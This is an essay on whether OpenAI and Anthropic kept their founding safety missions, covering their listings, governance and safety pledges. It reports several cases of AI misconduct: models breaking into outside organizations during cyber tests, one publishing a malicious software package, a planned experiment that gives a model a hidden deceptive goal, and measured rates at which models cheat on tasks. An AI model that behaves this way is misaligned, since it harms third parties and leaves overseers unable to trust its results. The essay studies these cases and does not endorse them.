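The delay came before the safety explanation. In late June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the date had stayed the same while the reason changed from valuation to readiness to safety.

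Altman may have been sincere in September. A listing soon after the Hugging Face attack would have distracted managers from repairing the company's security. It would also have been a bad time to sell shares, since investors would have asked about the attack. In November Brockman still expected OpenAI to be ready to go public in 2027, and the company was raising about $30 billion privately in the meantime (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). With that much private money available, OpenAI gave up little by waiting.

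OpenAI failed to make sacrifices for safety in its treatment of the Superalignment team, but it did better in 2026, when it gave up weeks of training and sales while a rival was gaining on it. This is enough to reject the claim that its safety mission has no effect on its conduct, but not enough to credit its founding, because the sacrifices were brief and the company had urgent reasons to be careful that year because of its own systems. A long pause after a year without incidents or investigations would be much better evidence of the founding's influence.

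## Has Anthropic kept its founding safety mission?

Anthropic describes its purpose much as it did in its early years, and in 2026 it accepted a costly conflict with the US government over what the military could do with its models. But it also dropped its firmest written promise, which was to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Its founders, with help from its employees, can probably overrule the trust that oversees its mission.

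### A mission that required competing

The seven founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. TIME reported in 2024 that Amodei had been vice president for research there and had written most of OpenAI's Charter. The Charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safer rival, and within about three years its main author had helped set up a competitor.

Anthropic's founders did not think they could make AI safe by studying it from the outside. Jared Kaplan, a founder and former physics professor, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models", meaning the most advanced models. Vox sat in on the planning of one such experiment. Researchers wanted to give a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, the goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible while hiding that goal from users. They would then see whether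 standard training removed the deception. A weak model might fail to deceive anyone because it was weak, so researchers could learn little from it about stronger ones.

Frontier models are expensive to build. In an investor pitch that leaked in 2023, Anthropic sought up to $5 billion over two years for models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". Vox acknowledged that a company's claim to need billions for safety research could look self-serving. NPR reported that Amodei later called Anthropic's approach a "middle way" between leaving the technology to others and building it recklessly.

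OpenAI's founders had promised to work without needing a financial return, so its growth into a large business was evidence of change. Anthropic's growth is harder to interpret because commercial competition was part of its mission from the start. The growth doesn't show that Anthropic has drifted, but it doesn't show that it has stayed committed to safety either, since a company that cared nothing for safety would have wanted the customers and money just as much.

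Anthropic could also use its founders' belief to justify almost any decision, since it could defend each new investor, contract or faster model as necessary for staying at the frontier. To test whether it has kept its mission, we need a limit that it set fairly early and would sometimes have reason to break. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, described such a limit to TIME, saying the founders did not want competition to pressure them into launching a model they were not sure was safe. He accepted that this could cost the company money, because longer testing makes researchers more confident in a model but leaves less time to profit from having the best one on the market.

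### The wording of the mission

In 2024 TIME described Anthropic's mission as ensuring that "transformative AI helps people and society flourish". When Anthropic later announced a new trustee, it described the mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI". But when Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in 2026, Anthropic described it as "the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

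OpenAI's removal of "safe" from its mission statement counted against it, so the same change at Anthropic deserves the same scrutiny, though it seems to matter less here. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (Loops, 2026) quotes "responsible" wording from the company's pre-listing legal charter. Anthropic kept almost the same wording in its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to register its shares, so it did not rewrite its legal purpose for public investors. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic also wrote in the filing that it wanted to help bring humanity "safely" into an era of transformative AI.

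Anthropic also told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers were irresponsible. The blogger Zvi objected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned this danger only briefly and in the passive voice. He thought Anthropic was trying to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company, and that it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

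The warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are weak evidence of conviction about safety. Anthropic wrote that its models might behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways" and that a catastrophic incident could cause damages too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A company that omits a known danger from its prospectus risks lawsuits, so even one without a safety mission would have had reason to include these warnings.

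### The promise to pause

Anthropic once made a much more demanding promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Like OpenAI's Charter, the policy came more than two years after its company was founded.

Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 relies instead on published plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and on assessments called Risk Reports.

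Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. This follows from the founders' belief that they had to be at the frontier to have any influence. It is also possible that Anthropic would have rewritten the old pledge as soon as it applied, in which case the pledge protected nobody and withdrawing it in advance was at least honest.

The critics who accused Anthropic of retreating still have the stronger argument. Anthropic has kept its promise to pause only for when it has a significant lead, which is when pausing would hurt it least, and it judges for itself whether its lead is significant. Suppose three developers with this policy are equally advanced, and each believes its next model is dangerous. None has a significant lead, so none would have to pause. The founders also knew they had competitors when they made the pledge in 2023, so competition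 alone can't explain why they changed their minds.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate the pace of their progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators on its own, but it didn't commit to slowing down alone. Zvi found the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic treated pacing as a task for the whole industry. The essay is consistent with version 3.0 and doesn't restore the earlier pledge.

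Amodei's promise at the listing was stronger. He said Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He made no exception for cases where a competitor was close. Taken literally, his statement renewed the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February, but it did not amend the company's policy.

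His promise also fits poorly with the company's business plan. According to Zvi, Anthropic told investors that its core plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. NPR reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers were using AI tools. Amodei may still slow down when he thinks it necessary, but the company was speeding up when he made the promise.

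Anthropic still states the same general purpose and still features safety prominently in its formal documents, which is the easy part of this test. But Anthropic has withdrawn the commitment that would have limited it most, and so fails the part that mattered most to its conduct.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding. Israel told TIME that this status gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate" to put safety ahead of profit. The founders also had to decide who would choose the board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created a class of stock called Class T for the trust when it closed a funding round in 2023. The trustees personally own no shares in the company. Israel told Vox that Anthropic's board and some observers had picked the first five trustees, who would choose their successors without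 a veto from the company's executives.

The trust gained its power to elect directors in stages. At first it could elect one of five, and TIME reported that this would rise to three of five in November 2024. Zinner (2026) writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust gained the right to elect four of seven in February 2026.

However, the trust did not always use these powers. In early October 2026, Loops noted that the trust had not filled one of its four board seats, which had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Amodei, who as chief executive could break a tie. The shareholder directors could therefore have outvoted the trust's directors in the months before the listing.

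For the listing, Anthropic divided its stock into five classes, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Main holders | Votes on general matters | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but it elects most directors | No |
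| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None, except on a few special matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

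Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4 percent, but their Class N shares gave them no general vote. Zinner points out that suppliers have other rights, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw on their financing. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence Anthropic's safety decisions.

### Does the trust control three seats or four?

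The trust elects four of the seven directors, but one of them also needs someone else's approval, according to Zinner, who cites the final prospectus. News reports disagreed about whether the trust controls three or four seats. In the *Form S-1*, Anthropic stated that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board.

The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that person, according to an Associated Press article that Boston 25 News published. The Associated Press expected the founders to control this committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires an independent committee, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic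 qualifies because the trust elects most of its directors. The trust's power to elect a majority therefore allows a founder to help decide who fills the trust's fourth seat.

In a dispute, the trust could replace three directors by itself, and the founders could replace the three that shareholders elect. The seventh director would have the deciding vote, and neither side alone could remove that person. This gives the trust real influence, but less control than "a majority of the board" suggests.

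The trust's influence is also slow. NDTV Profit explained that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, and Popular AI noted that Anthropic explicitly denied the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a new model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to delay it, or else replace enough of them to change the decision, and the company might release the model first.

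The trustees would also need to recognize the danger. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He left the trust in 2024 for a government post. Later appointments include Bernanke, an economist, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Zvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. A former central banker may be better at resisting pressure than a computer scientist, but he will probably depend more on Anthropic's staff to explain the risks.

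### Who can dissolve the trust?

Anthropic has always left stockholders a way to overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) says that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. This was meant to protect stockholders if the trustees acted badly, and the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that the details were secret and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

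After the listing, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. If the founders' 50.1 percent counted toward that majority, they could dissolve it alone. But Zvi concluded from the prospectus that they would need the employees' support, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School also described an alliance of founders and employees against the trustees. Either way, outside investors can't dissolve the trust unless every founder agrees.

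The trust is therefore much better protected from investors than from the people who run the company. The founders and employees also have a lot of money at stake. Each founder owns shares worth more than $20 billion and would keep about $4 billion after giving away the 80 percent they have pledged to charity. Zvi adds that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes will often keep less of the money. This should weaken their personal interest in a high share price, though people who plan to give shares away may also want them to be worth as much as possible.

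By the founders' design, the trust may become stronger as they leave, whereas most founding structures are at greater risk once their founders have gone. International Business Times reported that if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. No rival to the trust would then hold a permanent majority of the general vote.

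Anthropic has kept its public benefit status and added a trust after its founding. This structure protects its safety mission against pressure from outside investors, but its protection against the founders themselves is much less certain, because they can block a fourth trust director and may be able to abolish the trust with their employees' help. There is no public sign that the trust has ever opposed the founders on safety.

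### What Anthropic held back

The earliest sacrifice Anthropic's supporters mention is delaying Claude's release. Anthropic says it trained the first version in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic offered Claude commercially the following March. Vox confirmed that only users approved by Anthropic could try the first version, but did not mention a delay.

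If Anthropic could have released a popular chatbot before ChatGPT, it gave up a great deal by waiting. But outsiders can't tell how good its 2022 model was, or whether such a small company could have served millions of people. The delay is plausible evidence of a sacrifice, though most of the information about it comes from Anthropic, which benefits from the story.

Anthropic has also given up revenue from some products that its rivals sell. It wrote in its prospectus that it had chosen not to develop "commercially attractive offerings, such as image and video generation models", because it wanted to use its computing power for research and safety, according to The Straits Times. But a company with limited computing power might have made the same choice simply to concentrate on its business customers, and Anthropic didn't separate its spending on safety from its spending on other research.

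The restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 is a clearer case, because Anthropic had a finished model that customers wanted. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of similar strength, with safeguards against its use for cyberattacks and for dangerous work in biology and chemistry. The original Mythos remained limited to selected partners.

Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales and used the time to develop safeguards, which is roughly what Israel had said the founders wanted. But Anthropic thought it was ahead of its competitors at the time, so the decision is also consistent with version 3.0, under which it would hold back only if it had a significant lead.

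### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon is the best evidence that it will give up business for its principles. In early 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Negotiations broke down in February, and the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security". The designation threatened Anthropic's business with other government suppliers as well as the Pentagon.

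Anthropic could have avoided the designation by giving in, and its competitors were available to take the work. Unlike the Mythos decision, its refusal brought it into conflict with a customer that could punish it. AllMind's investor guide, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. If so, the refusal eventually did Anthropic less harm than it might have, but the company couldn't have known that in February.

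However, Anthropic was already doing military work. In November 2024 it agreed to make Claude available to American defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir, whose software the military uses for intelligence and targeting. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asked what part of this was "AI for humanity", and pointed out that many people had joined Anthropic because of its focus on safety.

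The Palantir agreement didn't break any clear founding promise. Amodei has argued that if careful companies don't build AI, they may leave it to authoritarian powers, and working with a democratic government fits that view. But a company that calls itself a guardian of humanity might have been more reluctant to help a military choose its targets. Anthropic set limits on its military work and kept to them, a narrower commitment than avoiding military work altogether.

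The Pentagon dispute was also about how a customer would use AI, whereas much of the founders' concern was about losing control of it. A company might refuse to build surveillance tools and still train a dangerous model to keep up with its competitors. The dispute is strong evidence that Anthropic is independent of political pressure, but weaker evidence that it would stop training when it should.

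### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic gave less weight to its principles when it needed money. In July 2025, *Wired* reported on a message in which Amodei told employees that the company would seek money from the Gulf. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators, but argued that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without the money. In September, Anthropic raised $13 billion in a round that valued it at $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). The investors included the Qatar Investment Authority, the sovereign wealth fund of a Gulf monarchy.

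This was a difficult position for someone who had warned of AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. He was at least candid about the conflict, and a minority investment doesn't give a government control of Anthropic's models. But his argument, which the founders' belief had made possible from the start, could justify taking money from almost anyone. Anthropic could have refused the money and grown more slowly, but in this case it chose growth.

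### Incidents and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's models also caused harm outside the company. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The breaches dated back to April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

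Anthropic responded by stopping its outside cyber evaluations and pausing only its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. Anthropic announced these steps in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Anthropic had a commercial reason not to interrupt its training. Zvi thought it was struggling relative to OpenAI that summer, partly because users disliked several of its models. Its revenue still grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. But this pause deserves the same skepticism as OpenAI's, because it too followed break-ins by the company's own models. It shows that Anthropic could slow some of its work for a few weeks, but it is not good evidence of why the company did so.

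### The listing

The stock market listing greatly increased the money at stake. Anthropic and its founders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to figures Anthropic (2026) published the next day. Together with a $26 billion private sale, this came to nearly $120 billion. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion of it. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion.

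The founders together held about 1.7 billion shares at the end of September, according to prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They sold 23.6 million, or about 1.4 percent, for almost $2 billion. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so most of the staff's wealth still depends on the share price. Tallarita told NPR that the price would react if managers made safety decisions that hurt profits, and that private investors would then have reason to press them. Those investors can't outvote the founders, but employees who recommend a delay could lose some of their own savings as a result.

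Anthropic also has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, by Zinner's estimate, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic will owe many of these payments whether or not it has a new model to sell, so a long pause would be more expensive now than in 2021.

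In the short term, though, the listing made a pause easier to afford. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. Together with the proceeds of the listing, that would cover computing bills of $70.7 billion a year for about three and a half years, if the company spent the money on nothing else. Amodei said the improved finances would strengthen the company's resolve. At the least, Anthropic couldn't plausibly claim in 2027 that a delay of a few months would bankrupt it.

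Anthropic partly passes the test of making sacrifices for safety. It refused the Pentagon and suffered real consequences, and it held back Mythos when it could have sold it. But it also took Gulf money to keep growing, and it paused some training after incidents that would have alarmed any company. There is no public case of it stopping development of a frontier model while a competitor was close behind, without an incident prompting it. Anthropic went public only weeks ago, so there has been little time to see whether public shareholders will change how it acts.

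## Is imprinting the best explanation of how the two laboratories behave?

Circumstances explain more of OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct than their founding does. Competition best explains their weaker safety pledges, and accidents best explain most of their pauses in 2026. The strongest evidence for imprinting is Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. But Anthropic's founders were still running the company then, so their beliefs at the time would explain the refusal just as well.

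### What each explanation predicts

The two companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and both need enormous sums from investors. Both can use a reputation for safety to sell their products, and governments can punish either one when something goes wrong. Any of these pressures could shape their conduct regardless of how they were founded. The effects of imprinting are easiest to distinguish from the effects of these pressures when both companies face the same shock, such as a rival's new model or a demand from the government.

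| Explanation | What should happen after a shared shock | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imprinting | The companies respond differently, in line with their founding, and the difference lasts | They respond alike, or differ in ways unrelated to their founding |
| Competition | They converge, and whichever is falling behind loosens its rules first | A company that is losing ground accepts a further delay |
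| Dependence on investors | The company that needs money sooner gives way | Companies that can pay their own way do the same |
| Reputation | Each keeps the safety practices that customers and recruits can see | A company drops a well-known promise |
| Governments and incidents | Each changes soon after an order or an accident | A company restrains itself without either |

If imprinting explains why the two laboratories behave differently, the differences must match how each was founded. OpenAI began as a nonprofit committed to openness, while Anthropic began as a business that put safety first. If those beginnings still matter, we would expect Anthropic to keep safety commitments that OpenAI gives up.

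The two laboratories' legal forms have already converged. Gadinis (2026) notes that the leading AI developers have moved toward the public benefit corporation, the form that Anthropic had from the start and OpenAI adopted in 2025. He adds that the form distributes authority over safety decisions but does not determine what those decisions should be, so two companies that share it could still behave very differently.

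Similar conduct is harder to interpret because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Competition may have made the two companies alike, or Anthropic's founders may have brought habits with them from OpenAI. Comparing both companies with developers founded independently of OpenAI can help distinguish these explanations, since those developers face the same competition.

### Weakened safety pledges

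The *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. If competition drove the companies' behavior, we would expect them all to weaken such pledges. The four companies have different founders, ages and legal forms, and Meta had no founding safety mission.

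Some of the new wording refers to competitors. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several developers measured risk relative to their rivals, which could allow all of them to lower their standards together.

OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic withdrew its pledge. One of the index's reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board", but that retreat can't have caused OpenAI's earlier change. Anthropic's delay might be a small trace of its founding, though it ended up with a similar position.

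Anthropic was reportedly preparing to list its shares when it changed its policy, so dependence on investors fits the timing. That explanation doesn't fit Google and Meta, which can pay for AI from their existing businesses. Reputation explains the change least well, because outsiders easily remember a promise to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped the promise.

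### Military contracts

Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also reversed their bans on military use, according to the Future of Life Institute. They joined Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the French developer Mistral in seeking defense work. Again, companies with very different origins moved in the same direction.

Anthropic then broke the pattern by refusing the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and lost the contract as a result. Competition should lead a company to accept terms its rivals are willing to accept, and xAI had committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints". Government pressure doesn't explain the refusal either, since the government was pushing for acceptance. Reputation might, because the refusal could have pleased recruits and some customers. But Anthropic couldn't be sure that their approval would make up for the government's retaliation.

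Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is evidence for imprinting, with two reservations. We could attribute a difference between the laboratories to their founding only if we knew that the Pentagon demanded the same terms from OpenAI and that OpenAI accepted them. Anthropic's limits were also narrow. When reporters asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

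### The pauses of 2026

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said within days of each other that they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute observed that all three made this conditional on other companies and countries stopping at the same time, so none would have to go first. If competition explains how the companies behave, this is the sort of promise we would expect.

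Both laboratories nevertheless paused some training voluntarily that August, after their models had broken into other organizations' systems. These incidents explain the pauses better than the companies' founding does. OpenAI, which had the more dramatic accident, showed restraint at least as broad as Anthropic's, although Anthropic was founded to be more careful. Competition alone can't explain why OpenAI stopped while Anthropic was gaining on it, but it may explain why both companies restarted within weeks.

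The two companies came closest to facing an identical shock when the US government intervened in their model releases. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. It then asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and OpenAI did not release the model to the public until 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Both companies complied, but a company has little choice about such an order, so their similar responses are weak evidence of how either would behave if left alone.

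Anthropic has more often moved first. It promised to admit outside evaluators before OpenAI did, and Amodei has since published a second essay on pacing AI that lists steps Anthropic has taken unilaterally, according to Zvi in *AI #197*. This small difference is in the direction imprinting predicts, but a company that earned more than its rival from looking careful would also act this way.

### Founders who are still in charge

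Founders still lead both laboratories, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at OpenAI and Dario and Daniela Amodei at Anthropic, so one of the conditions that could have produced an imprint hasn't changed. If Dario Amodei turns down a contract because he thinks it is wrong, the company's early years may have nothing to do with it, since a chief executive hired last year with the same beliefs would also have turned it down.

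The two explanations predict different behavior when a founder's present view conflicts with a commitment the company made earlier. Anthropic's leaders withdrew their promise to pause and OpenAI's removed the cap on profits, so neither commitment restrained the people in power. One could still defend imprinting by saying that Anthropic's true imprint was the belief in staying at the frontier, which has survived, but that means defining the imprint after seeing the result.

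OpenAI's loss of several early leaders, including Musk, Sutskever and Amodei, is at best a partial test of imprinting, because some of those departures created Anthropic. Suppose 40 of a laboratory's 100 researchers care strongly about safety, and 10 of the 40 leave to start a rival. The share who care strongly falls to a third at the old laboratory and starts at 100 percent at the new one. The two would then differ partly because of who moved between them, and an observer who treated them as separate cases would overestimate how much each laboratory's founding had shaped it.

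OpenAI is only about eleven years old and Anthropic nearly six, whereas the studies of banks and cities found effects that had lasted for decades. A comparison of only two companies also cannot average out luck, such as which founder happened to become chief executive.

### DeepMind, xAI and Meta

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders obtained a ban on military uses of their technology and a promise of an ethics board. In February 2025 Google dropped its own ban on using AI for weapons, while co-founder Demis Hassabis was still running DeepMind. A founder's presence may therefore do little to preserve a founding condition if the founder works for someone else. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

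Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, but the company had given up that status by May 2024. Although Musk had full control of xAI, its founding structure lasted only about a year. He also sued OpenAI over its nonprofit mission in 2024. The index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

Meta, which began as a social network, now does better than xAI in the index. It has published a safety framework that covers loss of control over AI, and it pays outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. It may have done this because of the law. The institute noted that five developers, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Regulation can evidently produce some of the practices expected from a founding mission.

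### Do ratings favor companies founded on safety?

The index allows a broader comparison because it covers nine developers. Seven experts on AI and its governance reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to the protection of whistleblowers. They graded the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). The table shows the overall scores and the scores for three of the six areas.

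| Developer | Overall score | Governance | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
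| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F | No |

The top three are the companies whose founders were most concerned about the dangers of advanced AI. If founding concerns had no connection with the scores, those three would have only a 1 in 84 chance of taking the first three places. Counting xAI as a fourth company with a founding mission raises the chance to 1 in 21. This is some evidence for imprinting, but the same three companies also build some of the most capable models. A developer with a dangerous model has more to test and gets closer attention from regulators, whatever its founders believed.

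Disclosure matches the ranking even better than founding does. The institute sent every developer a survey, and the five that answered took the top five places. The best companies may have been the most willing to answer, but whether a developer answered is itself one of the ranking's indicators. The reviewers also relied mainly on public information, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims or easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

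Scores can also change faster than a founding mission could explain. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. Seven months later, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. xAI returned no survey for the summer edition, for the first time since the original edition, so some of its fall may reflect the missing survey rather than worse conduct.

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is only 0.38 points. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed about the gap. The reviewers' evidence also ended on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed.

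In the Future of Life Institute's index, all three leading companies received their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Concern for reputation would produce this result, since a company gets more credit for what outsiders can see, and the institute publishes the index partly to put pressure on companies' reputations. But the grades could also differ because publishing a document is much easier than working out how to control such a system.

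Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, looked only at written safety frameworks. They scored 12 developers on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A developer that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

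Anthropic's first place here adds less support than it appears to. The scores measure what companies promised, not what they did, and Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, after the assessment. The institute also used SaferAI's criteria and evidence to grade safety frameworks, so the two ratings are not independent.

Tests of the models don't depend on what the companies disclose. In late 2026 the start-up Gray Swan measured how often AI models cheated to get a good score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's best models, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is equivalent to less than one of the 25 scenarios tested.

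Google's models did best on another test, which measured how well models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, so no developer was consistently the safest. Customers also want models that do the work they are given, so a low rate of cheating is commercially useful. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, although Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

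The ratings support a weak link between founding concerns and safety practice. They don't show that founding is the cause, and they are too coarse to rank Anthropic's safety reliably above OpenAI's.

### Tallarita's argument about drift

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, Tallarita (2023) argued that Altman's dismissal and return show that even an inventive structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. He used the term "amoral drift", which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined for the way companies shed social commitments under market pressure.

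*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes a bidder who offers to buy a company and raise its profits by abandoning its scruples. Each shareholder knows that her few shares are unlikely to decide the outcome. Suppose she would pay $1,000 to prevent the resulting harm but has a one in a million chance of casting the deciding vote. Voting against the bid is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she accepts the higher price, and so do the others. Directors who expect such a bid abandon the scruples themselves before it arrives.

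Anthropic's founders have blocked this route by keeping a majority of the votes, but Tallarita also described pressures that don't require a takeover, which Matteo Gatti summarizes in his Jotwell review of the article. A rival can hire away the staff of a company that restrains itself, as Microsoft was ready to do in 2023, and use their knowledge without the restraints. A company that strictly rules out profit will also raise less money than one that stays vague. The Harvard chapter describes a further danger from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, who keep their influence even when shareholders lose power.

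If this argument is right, both laboratories should drift however they began, and the one with the stricter founding structure should have to loosen it more. That is roughly what happened. OpenAI loosened its limits on profit twice as it needed more money, while Anthropic had accepted ordinary investors from the start and had less to loosen.

The best reply is that these structures were never meant to defeat the profit motive. The lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the founders believed safety and commercial success went together, and described the trust as a "modest experiment" in pursuing both. The fair comparison would then be with an ordinary company, which might have given in to the Pentagon. But the Harvard chapter points out that courts already give directors of ordinary companies wide freedom to consider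 other interests, so the legal form may have added little.

Tallarita partly agrees with the defenders. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes him as saying that the best hope for private governance is to "strike an alliance with the profit motive". But such an alliance lasts only while safety is profitable, so he thought governments would eventually have to take over.

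Another criticism is that a mission's guardians may do too much. Fried and Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI's directors nearly wiped out its investors in 2023 and may have made the company less safe, because several safety-minded researchers later left. They prefer Anthropic's design because stockholders can dissolve the trust, which should make the trustees more careful. But outside investors can now use that power only if every founder agrees, so it protects their money less than it protects the founders' judgment.

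Tallarita is more persuasive than his critics on written promises and legal structures, most of which have loosened as the companies grew. His critics can point to a refused contract and several pauses that probably cost the companies money. But there is no public sign that Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation forced the executives to make any of those decisions.
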